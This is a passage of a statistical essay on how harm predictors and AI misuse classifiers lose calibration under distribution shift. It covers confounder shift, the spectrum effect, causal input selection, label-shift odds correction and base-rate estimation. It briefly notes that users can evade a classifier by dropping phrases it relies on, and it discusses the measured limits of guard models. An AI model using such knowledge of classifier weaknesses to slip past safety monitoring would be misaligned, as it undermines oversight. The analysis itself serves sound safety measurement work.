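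### Omitted causes and unfamiliar inputs

Even a predictor that is right about every input can fail if some cause of the outcome is missing from its inputs. Take the safer type of task again, and suppose its 10% risk is an average over two kinds of user. Novices cause harm 5% of the time and experts 30% of the time, and one user in five is an expert:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

If the share of experts rises to three in five, the risk for the same type of task doubles to 20%. The forecast is based only on the type of task, so it stays at 10%. Each user is as dangerous as before, but P(Y | X) has changed because X leaves out the user's skill.

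From the data alone, this would look like a change in the mechanism. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that P(Y | X) can change because the mechanism changed, because an unobserved cause became more or less common, or because of how people selected the sample. These cases look the same statistically but require different repairs. If skill is the unobserved cause, recording it and including it in the model may be enough, but old data on skill won't help if the mechanism has changed.

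Multicalibration doesn't solve this problem if the developer defines the subgroups by the recorded inputs. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the method to changes in P(Y | X) by defining groups by inputs and outcomes together. The collection of groups must include every ratio between the new and old joint distributions, so the developer has to anticipate how the relationship between inputs and outcomes might change.

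The theorem also requires that the old data cover the new inputs. If a third type of task appears only in deployment, the old setting provides no evidence about its risk, so a forecast for it is an extrapolation. In practice, forecasts need more data than the theorem requires. Ten examples of a task meet the theorem's requirement, but if the true risk is 10%, there is about a one in three chance that none of the ten ends in harm.

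This condition seems particularly hard to meet for dangerous capabilities, though this is an inference from the theorem and van Amsterdam does not discuss it. When a model is the first to pass a difficult test, nobody has seen what tends to follow a pass.

### When one cause produces both the score and the harm

Neither half of the result covers capability scores, because the score and the harm are effects of a common cause. A made-up example shows how much can change. Each model in a population has either high or low capability. High-capability models pass a test with probability 0.9 and lead to harm with probability 0.5. Low-capability models pass with probability 0.2 and lead to harm with probability 0.05. Among models with the same capability, those that pass the test are as likely to lead to harm as those that fail.

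If 20% of models have high capability, the share that pass is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

and the share that both pass and lead to harm is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.098

The probability of harm given a pass is therefore 0.098 / 0.34, or about 0.29. The same arithmetic for a population in which 80% of models have high capability gives the last column here:

| | 20% high capability | 80% high capability |
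|---|---|---|
| Harm, given a pass | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Harm, given a fail | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Pass, given harm (sensitivity) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fail, given no harm (specificity) | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Neither calibration nor discrimination carries over. Every number in the table has changed, even though the test and the consequences of each level of capability are the same. The second row may matter most to anyone who is reassured when a model fails the test. In the more capable population, a model that fails is three times as likely to lead to harm, because more of the failures are capable models that underperformed on the test.

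Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift. They describe it as an important special case of joint shifts, in which several parts of the distribution change at once, and they think joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare".

The loss of calibration depends on how closely the test tracks capability. If high-capability models passed 99% of the time and low-capability ones 1% of the time, harm given a pass would be 0.48 in the first population and 0.50 in the second. A pass would then be almost equivalent to high capability, so the prediction would be nearly causal. Sensitivity would still change, from 0.71 to 0.97, as expected in causal prediction. Measuring capability, the common cause, more accurately can therefore largely preserve calibration, provided the link from capability to harm is the same in both settings.

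### A test on heart-disease models

Van Amsterdam also checked the theory against real predictors. He used a review by Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, which collected 2,030 tests of published models on new groups of patients. He treated prognostic models, which forecast a later event, as causal, and diagnostic models, which identify a present disease, as anticausal. If the theory holds, the AUC should vary more between settings for the prognostic models.

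He dropped studies without the necessary figures, which left 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the change in AUC as a fraction of the original AUC's distance above 0.5. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 is a loss of 0.06 out of 0.30, or 20%. The variance of this change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.41 to 15.10).

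The direction is as predicted, and the ratio is large. But only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic, so the comparison depends heavily on a few studies. His F-test assumes that the changes are independent and normally distributed. Independence is doubtful because many validations concern the same model, and an F-test can be badly wrong when the data aren't normal.

Other explanations are possible. Wessler and colleagues found that models lost a median of 3.7% of their discrimination when the new patients closely resembled the original ones, and 17.2% when the resemblance was distant. If researchers tended to validate the diagnostic models on more similar patients, those models would vary less whatever the causal direction. Sample size could also contribute, since the median validation in the review had only 68 patients with the outcome, and small studies give noisy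 AUCs. Van Amsterdam himself says that equating diagnosis with anticausal prediction may be too crude.

The test also covers only half of the theory. The studies in the review had assessed calibration in too many different ways to provide usable figures, so van Amsterdam couldn't check whether prognostic models stay calibrated.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, provide some of the missing evidence. They ran 104 models from the same registry on patient records from clinical trials, for a total of 158 validations. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. To isolate the effect of a different spread of risks, they then calculated the AUC each model would have had on the new patients if its predictions had been exactly right. About half of the loss came from the narrower spread of risks among the new patients. For models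 of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the spread explained almost all of a fall from 0.76 to 0.70. This fits the causal account well.

The calibration results fit less well. In the 132 validations where Gulati and colleagues could assess it, the median calibration slope was 0.64. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The typical error in the predicted probability was about half the average risk. These models forecast later events from patients' characteristics, so calibration should have held if the models had been right to begin with and only the mix of patients had changed.

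These results don't refute the theorem, because its assumptions probably failed in several ways at once. Developers may have fitted the models too closely to their original data, treatments differed between periods, and important causes were surely missing. But the results are a reason not to expect calibration to survive merely because a prediction runs from cause to effect. The slope was better where clinical experts had judged the old and new patients to be similar (0.77) than where they had not (0.59).

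### The spectrum effect

An objection from medicine to the discrimination half of the result is decades older than the result itself. Sensitivity and specificity often change with how common a disease is, which they shouldn't do if they depend only on P(X | Y). Doctors call this the spectrum effect.

The largest body of evidence comes from *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Within each group of comparable studies, it compared the quarter with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87% at low prevalence would therefore have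 about 85% and 75% at high prevalence. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review of 23 meta-analyses, also found that specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose, but found no consistent pattern for sensitivity.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this happens. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, as diabetes is by blood glucose. A test that measures the trait with some error will mostly misclassify people close to the cutoff. When a disease is rare, a larger share of those who have it tend to be just over the cutoff, so the test misses a larger share of them.

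In their hypothetical example, a doctor is choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. Another study evaluated the same test in the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so a positive result at the same base rate would mean only a 50% chance. A doctor who adjusted the first study's results only for the base rate would be far too confident in a positive result.

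The underlying trait causes both the test result and the yes-or-no diagnosis. Predicting the diagnosis from the test result is therefore common-cause prediction, although it looks anticausal, and a shift in the trait changes both the base rate and P(X | Y). Van Amsterdam accepts much of this, noting that a disease may be an abstraction and that a diagnosis may combine several effects of one biological process.

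The objection limits how often the proof applies but doesn't invalidate it. The extent of that limit is harder to judge, since Murad and colleagues observed an association across studies and couldn't isolate its cause. Errors in the reference diagnosis can produce a similar pattern, as can differences between studies in the threshold for a positive result. Still, so many studies show the same pattern that constant sensitivity should be checked rather than assumed from the causal direction.

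Harmful use surely varies in degree too, so it is reasonable to expect a spectrum effect in misuse classifiers, although this is an inference from the medical evidence. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of blatant requests and 60% of borderline ones. On a test set that is 80% blatant, its sensitivity is 88%. Among real users whose harmful requests are 80% borderline, its sensitivity is 67%, even though it still catches the same share of each kind. Murad and colleagues advise researchers to report results separately by severity when severity varies a lot. If evaluators did the same for misuse, they could reweight the two figures for a new population, which they can't do with the 88% alone.

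## Choosing the inputs: causes only, or everything that predicts

Someone building a predictor of harm can use only the causes of the outcome, hoping that the prediction will then hold in a new setting, or use everything that improves accuracy in the data they have. In theory, using only causes is better if the new setting might differ drastically from the old one. But in a large test on real data, models that used every predictive input did better.

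### The argument for causes only

Suppose an outcome Y has a cause X and an effect S, with

Y = X + N

S = Y + M

where N and M are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts that Y equals X. Its mean squared error is 1, which comes entirely from N. A model that also uses S does better, because S carries some information about N. Its best prediction is the average of X and S, with an error of 0.5.

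In a new setting, a different measuring instrument adds a constant c to S. The error of the causal model is still 1, while the error of the other model becomes 0.5 + c²/4. If c is 1, that is 0.75, so the model that uses the effect is still more accurate. If c is 4, its error is 4.5. Because c can be arbitrarily large, so can this error.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) writes the general aim as choosing the parameters θ of a predictor to solve

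min over θ of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss]

where 𝒫 is the set of distributions that the predictor might meet. If 𝒫 contains everything that interventions on the inputs could produce, however strong, then the causal predictor is the solution. This assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y and that the mechanism producing Y stays the same. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) extends the result to some cases with hidden common causes. For example, it holds in linear models if the interventions create unlimited variation in the inputs in every direction.

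The guarantee is an upper bound on the average error, and that bound may be high. If the recorded causes have little influence on the outcome, the causal predictor will be about equally poor everywhere. It also may not be the best choice in any setting that actually occurs, as the example with c = 1 shows. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* accepts that other predictors can improve on the causal one when there is good reason to think the possible changes are limited. However, the guarantee for those predictors can fail if the changes turn out to be larger. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proposes a method that gives up some accuracy in the original setting for protection against shifts of limited strength.

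### Sixteen tasks with natural shifts

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with columns such as age and occupation, so Nastl and Hardt could consult existing research on which columns influence the outcome.

They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added inputs that might be causes, including those that the outcome also affects. For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to change how they eat. High blood pressure was anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of it.

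Each task divided naturally into domains, such as regions or types of insurance. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results, using methods that ranged from boosted decision trees to neural networks. They tuned the models on the training domains and tested them on a held-out domain. The accuracies below are approximate readings from their plots. Each range covers the different sets of inputs and a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome.

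| Task | Training domain | Held-out domain | Inputs: all / arguably causal / causal | Accuracy in held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 23 / 15 / 4 | 60% to 80% |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 / 17 / 4 | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Death in hospital | Patients not on Medicare | Medicare patients | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 87% to 89% |

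In all 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domain and the held-out one. Models with the arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with only the causal ones. In 7 tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Causal inputs didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains when the model used all the inputs than when it used just the causal ones. The drop was smaller with just the causal inputs in one task, predicting death in hospital, and the causal model achieved this by predicting survival for nearly everyone. In all five tasks that had anticausal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the held-out domain.

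Nastl and Hardt also tried five machine-learning methods that search for stable relationships across training domains. None beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks where the methods could be run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had similarly found, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that carefully run standard training matched specialised methods across seven image data sets.

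The income task is a better test than the diabetes task. In the diabetes task, always predicting "no diabetes" loses 4.7 percentage points of accuracy between domains, because diabetes is more common in the held-out group. The fitted models lost between about 4 and 5 points, so most of their loss probably reflects the base rate as well. In the income task, the choice of inputs makes a difference of up to 20 points.

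### Accuracy is not calibration

The study measured accuracy, which depends only on whether a prediction falls on the right side of a threshold. Suppose a type of case has a 10% risk in the old setting and a 30% risk in the new one. A classifier that always answers "no" for these cases has the highest possible accuracy on them in both settings, but a forecast of 10% is only a third of the true risk in the new one.

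Nastl and Hardt repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and reached the same conclusion. This answers the worry that the more common outcome dominated the results. But it doesn't show which inputs keep predicted probabilities correct, and we need correct probabilities to estimate total harm.

### Were the shifts too mild?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the non-causal inputs in these data sets hardly changed their relation to the outcome between domains. A model that uses them then gains information at little risk. They illustrate the alternative with a simulation in which

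y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r is a set of non-causal inputs, and s controls how r relates to the outcome. In training, s is 1. If s stays at 1, the model with all the inputs wins, but if s becomes −1, the causal model wins.

Suppose x and r are independent, r averages zero and the training data are plentiful. Then the extra error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all the inputs and to s² for the causal model. These are equal at s = 1/2, so the causal model is better only if the non-causal relationship loses more than half its strength.

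In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal inputs did better only when the shift was strong and acted solely on effects of the outcome. They don't dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs and that its supporters should produce real data sets where causal methods succeed.

A benchmark can also be built so that the relation between an input and the label reverses. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour helps predict the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in two domains where colour had its usual relation to the label, and poorly in one where the relation was the opposite. When the experimenters added another domain with the reversed relation, the worst result moved much closer to the typical one. The choice of domains can therefore decide whether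 a benchmark favours using only causes or using everything that predicts. Neither the simulations nor Colored MNIST shows how often such reversals occur in practice.

### Were the causal inputs the right ones?

Another objection is that Nastl and Hardt chose the causal inputs by judgement. Machlanski and colleagues looked at three tasks with large performance gaps and found that many supposedly causal inputs, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest shifts. They conclude that either some inputs were misclassified as causal or there were unmeasured common causes.

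Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the plots show the shift for one input at a time, and a true cause can look unstable when the other causes are left out.

To allow for mistakes in their classification, Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these selections beat using all the inputs. The exception was in predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested from the inputs improved accuracy in new schools. That skill is almost certainly a cause, so the exception doesn't support using only causal inputs.

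These checks handle one misclassified input well. They are less convincing if several inputs are misclassified, since the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets of inputs. If a cause was never recorded, no choice of inputs can restore it.

Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, think that unrecorded causes explain the whole pattern. They compared the same three kinds of input set. With XGBoost, a common decision-tree method, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal inputs and 77.0% with all inputs, so nearly all of the gain came from widening the causal set. With three of the four other methods, the arguably causal inputs did slightly better than the full set. This suggests that the narrow sets left out important causes, though the wider ones also contain inputs that are affected by the outcome.

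Their explanation is that a hidden cause influences both the inputs and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between settings. An input that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can then help by standing in for the hidden cause. Once the model has this stand-in, the outcome depends less on the setting. The survey year is one likely example from Nastl and Hardt's results. It carries information about the state of the economy, and accuracy in predicting income fell when they removed it. An earlier version of the paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), also reports that adding stand-ins for hidden causes makes models more robust.

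### Calibration in several settings at once

The replies suggest asking whether an input's relation to the outcome is stable, which is a different question from whether the input is a cause. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes using calibration to check this. Suppose a model gives some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on an input whose relation to illness differs between the hospitals.

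Formally, a predictor f is calibrated in several settings at once if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = α, E = e) = α

for every setting e and every score α that occurs there. A given score then means the same thing in each of these settings. Wald and colleagues call a correlation spurious when the outcome still depends on the setting after the score is known, so a predictor that meets the condition has no spurious correlation across the settings tested. It is also calibrated in any mixture of those settings.

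It is harder to know whether this extends to a setting nobody has tested, but the earlier example shows why it can. Suppose a model gives weight v to the effect S, and two settings are identical except that they add different constants to S. The average prediction differs between the settings by v times the difference in the constants, while the average outcome is the same. The model can therefore be calibrated in both only if v is zero.

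Wald and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with normally distributed inputs. In their classification theorem, a model gives no weight to any unstable input, and stays calibrated in new settings of the same kind, if it is calibrated in more than twice as many settings as there are unstable inputs. Ten unstable inputs therefore require at least 21 settings. The settings must also differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways.

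Two further assumptions matter for predictions of harm, namely that there are no hidden variables and that the setting does not affect the outcome directly. In the classification theorem, the base rate is also the same in every setting. If clinics had different base rates, checking calibration across them would make even the blood test from the previous section look spurious.

Calibration in every setting is also not enough to make a predictor useful, since a constant forecast can be calibrated. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with ordinary accuracy when choosing between models, adjusting a finished model's outputs, or training a model. They report significantly better performance in unseen domains on Colored MNIST and on four data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. This is some evidence that the approach works outside the conditions of the proofs. Nastl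 and Hardt did not include it in their tests of causal methods.

The theorem allows a model to use the effects of an outcome as inputs. In one of its two cases, every input is an effect, and the model keeps those whose relation to the outcome is stable. This fits Nastl and Hardt's result, since models that use all the inputs should do well when most of the non-causal ones have a stable relation to the outcome.

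### Choosing inputs for a harm prediction

None of these studies predicted harm from AI models, so applying their results to that problem is an inference. A particularly important difference from Nastl and Hardt's data seems to be that people who misuse AI have a strong reason to avoid detection, whereas people who fill in a census form aren't trying to defeat a model that predicts their income. If a classifier relies on a certain phrase, people who misuse AI can stop using it. That is an intervention on an effect of their intent, and they choose how strong it is. The worst-case argument is therefore more relevant to inputs that users can easily fake than it was to the 16 tasks.

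For other inputs, the evidence favours keeping whatever predicts well and checking its stability. Suppose a model uses the fact that a user mentions a hacking contest. On a training platform, 5% of requests with such a mention are harmful, compared with 50% on a general chatbot, where attackers have learned to use contests as an excuse. If each product supplies half of these requests, a model using only this input gives each one a 27.5% chance of being harmful. That estimate is calibrated for the pooled data but far too high for the training platform and far too low for the chatbot. Checking each product separately would expose the problem. The developer could then drop the input or add one that explains the difference, such as the type of product.

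Defences also differ between settings and affect harm directly. This violates one of Wald and colleagues' assumptions unless the model has defences as inputs. Even then, few developers will have enough settings for the theorem to apply. With five products, the theorem covers at most two unstable inputs.

A few known outcomes from the new setting can help an analyst choose the inputs. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the disease are safe inputs, but the relation between the disease and one symptom may have changed. An analyst can train two models on the old data, one with that symptom and one without it, and use the known outcomes from the new population to choose between them.

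For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, so half the difference requires about twice as many cases. With fewer cases than this, no method can reliably benefit from having the better candidate available. When the difference is small, though, choosing the wrong model adds little error.

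Serious harms are rare, so an analyst may have no data on outcomes in the new setting before a release. The analyst can still make the forecast twice, once with all the inputs and once without those that users could fake or that failed the check across products. If the two forecasts are close, the choice of inputs hardly matters. If they are far apart, it is safer to base safeguards on the higher one until outcome data are available.

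## Using a misuse classifier where misuse is rarer

Developers often test a misuse classifier on a set in which half the cases are harmful, but in ordinary traffic the share may be one in thousands. Predicting a user's intent from their text is anticausal, because the intent causes the text. If harmful and harmless users each write as they did in the test, moving to ordinary traffic changes only the share of harmful cases, which is a label shift. The classifier then separates harmful from harmless users as well as before, but the probabilities of harm it gives are much too high.

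A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities with one formula. Finding the base rate is much harder, and the usual method becomes unreliable when misuse is very rare.

### Correcting the odds

Suppose a share p of the test set is harmful, and the classifier gives a text x the correct probability s of being harmful. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

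s / (1 − s) = L(x) × p / (1 − p)

Here L(x) is the likelihood ratio, P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless), or how many times more often harmful users write x than harmless users do. Label shift doesn't change L(x), so where a share q is harmful, the odds are L(x) × q / (1 − q). Dividing one equation by the other removes L(x), which nobody can observe directly, and gives the corrected probability s′:

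s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Tasche gives an equivalent formula, which he credits to Saerens and colleagues (2002).

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01 flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results such a classifier would give on a million conversations from a test set where half are harmful, and on a million from traffic where 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

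| | Test set | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 475,000 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 0.9% |

The same correction applies to a single score. In the test, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is harmful. In the traffic, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.0009. A conversation in the traffic would need a test score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

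A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is plausible for a rare category. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This isn't misuse, but the measurement problem is the same, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures a lot. The base rate is seven times as high per user as per message, so a correction for the base rate has to use the same unit as the classifier.

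Without the label-shift assumption, knowing the base rate isn't enough to correct the scores, because, as Tasche points out, more than one adjustment gives the right average. Instead of using the odds formula, one could multiply every score by the same constant. Suppose the classifier in the example reports 99% for flagged conversations and 4.8% for the rest, which are correct for the test set. In the traffic, the odds formula reduces the 99% to 0.94%, while multiplying by a constant reduces it to 0.17%. Both sets of corrected scores average 1 in 10,000. But multiplying by a constant implies that only 17% of harmful conversations are flagged, which contradicts the measured sensitivity of 95%.

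### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled traffic

If the developer doesn't know q, the flag rate might reveal it. Let r be the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. Some flags come from harmful conversations and some from harmless ones, so

r = sensitivity × q + false positive rate × (1 − q)

and therefore

q = (r − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this for AI models that grade other models' answers, and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, the classifier flags 10,094 of a million conversations, so r is 0.010094 and

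q = (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001

This estimate is correct and required no labeled traffic. But it depends entirely on the 0.000094 by which the flag rate exceeds the false positive rate. An error of 0.0001 in the assumed false positive rate is as large as the misuse rate the developer is trying to estimate. If the developer assumes a false positive rate of 1% but the rate in the traffic is actually 1.01%, the estimate is about 2 in 10,000, twice the true misuse rate. If the false positive rate is actually 0.99%, the estimate is slightly below zero.

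More testing helps only if the sample is very large. To measure a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.0001 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3.8 million conversations known to be harmless. Even then, the margin of error would be as large as the base rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the base rate would take about 380 million conversations. They would also have to resemble the harmless part of the new traffic, since a precise estimate for a different population doesn't help.

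The classifier's sensitivity matters much less than its false positive rate when misuse is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false positives distort a measured rate in proportion to the false positive rate divided by the base rate. In the example this ratio is 100, so the raw flag rate overstates misuse about a hundredfold. Raising the sensitivity from 0.95 to 1 would hardly change that, but halving the false positive rate would halve the overstatement. The paper also warns that error rates from a convenient validation set may differ from those in the traffic, and a correction based on them would then be wrong.

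*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, avoids the problem by narrowing the population first. It concludes that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applies the estimator only to reports that an initial search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. Misuse teams could similarly apply the estimator only to conversations selected by a filter that takes little compute. The estimate for those conversations would be much more stable, but it wouldn't count any misuse that the filter missed.

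### What published flag rates can tell us

Real classifiers can have false positive rates much lower than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a shadow deployment, where the system scored production traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

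Strictly, this figure is a flag rate. It is also close to an upper limit on the false positive rate, which would be 0.05% if every flag were wrong. If instead 1 query in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught 95% of the harmful queries, the false positive rate would be about 0.04% and 19% of the flags would be right. Both cases fit the published figure equally well, so we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the system was catching any misuse.

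The paper also shows how much a flag rate can vary between populations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two other systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The differences are about three and six times a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Different amounts of misuse might explain part of these differences. A developer who used the 0.1% from WildChat as the false positive rate in production would get a negative estimate of misuse there.

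Small samples add further uncertainty. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the system increased refusals by 0.38%, or about 19 conversations, on a random sample of 5,000. If we treat those 19 as a simple count, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The width of that interval is many times a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the estimate is too imprecise to detect misuse that rare.

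### Maximum likelihood and newer methods

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses only whether the classifier flagged each conversation. Maximum-likelihood methods use the classifier's scores and find the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes the standard procedure, expectation maximization. The procedure starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score for that guess, and takes the average corrected score as the next guess. It repeats these steps until the guess stops changing.

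With the two scores from the example, a starting guess of 50% becomes 5.8% after one round, 1.2% after two and 0.6% after three, and settles at 0.01%. But like the formula, the procedure is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the true rate is 1.01%, the estimate settles at about 0.02%, and if the true rate is 0.99%, it goes to zero. Using a full range of scores should help, because a few conversations may have scores so high that harmless ones almost never get them. But the developer then has the same problem with those high scores, and has to know exactly how rare they are among harmless conversations.

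Zhang and colleagues report that earlier comparisons found maximum likelihood more accurate than methods based on counts of correct and incorrect labels, provided that the developer first calibrates the classifier well. Maximum likelihood approaches the true base rate only if every predicted probability is correct. Their own method doesn't require this. It accepts the classifier's most confident labels first, uses them to estimate the base rate, and updates that estimate as it works through the less certain cases. It outperformed expectation maximization on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two image collections with ten classes each. This is encouraging for moderate shifts, but the method seems unlikely to help when misuse is very rare, because confident mistakes on even 2 in 10,000 harmless conversations would outnumber the real cases.

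In simulations from *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), calibration worsened as the classifier's scores moved further from their correct values. Several prevalence estimators then became less precise, and their confidence intervals contained the true prevalence less often. Half of the validation set was positive, as in many misuse test sets.

Two recent theoretical papers make the uncertainty clearer without removing it:

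- Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves limits on the error of maximum-likelihood estimates, including when some of the new data come from neither of the original classes. The limit depends on how much of the data is foreign, whatever its nature. For misuse, however, even 1 foreign conversation in 1,000 would be ten times the base rate in the example.
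- *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives a range for the ratio between each class's new share and its old one, instead of a single estimate. This suits rare misuse better, since a range that includes zero tells the developer that the data can't distinguish a little misuse from none.

### Whether the original scores are calibrated

The odds correction assumes that the scores were right in the test set, and they often aren't. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models, which developers train to detect harmful content. The test used about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

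All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu measured their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, at about 13 to 37 percentage points. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, the guard models had an average calibration error of 13 points, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. But calibration didn't guarantee good detection, as two of the guards missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Hu also cites an earlier audit by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found overconfidence in guard models, nine of which it tested.

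Temperature scaling fixed much of this. The method divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled data. It reduced the general-purpose models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. But Hu fitted it on balanced data, so the result is calibrated for a base rate of one half. A new base rate shifts the logarithm of the odds by a constant. Division can't reproduce that shift, so a developer needs both to divide by the first constant and to add the second.

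Skipping the temperature step can make the corrected probability far too high. Suppose a model reports 0.99 and the right temperature is 3, near the low end of the range Hu found. The properly scaled probability is 0.82. Corrected to a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the raw score gives about 0.0098 and the scaled score about 0.00046. A score that was 17 percentage points too high in the test therefore leads to a 21-fold overestimate in traffic.

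The best choice of classifier also depends on the base rate. Hu compares models by their expected cost per item,

cost = (1 − q) × false positive rate + q × λ × miss rate

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal costs, the cheapest model when at most 5% of content is harmful is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but flags only 10% of harmless ones. At 1 in 10,000, flagging nothing would be cheaper still, unless a miss cost over 2,100 times as much as a false alarm. For the classifier in the worked example, the break-even ratio is about 105. A flag that is right 0.9% of the time can therefore be well worth reviewing if the harm in question is serious enough.

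### When the correction no longer applies

Everything so far assumes that harmful and harmless users each write as they did in the test. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a harmfulness score when the prompts change. They computed the score from a language model's internal activity before it answered, and trained it on one collection of prompts. They then applied it to paraphrases, translations, and a separate collection called WildJailbreak. In the table, F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The refitted threshold uses labels from a fifth of the new data.

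| Prompts | AUC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
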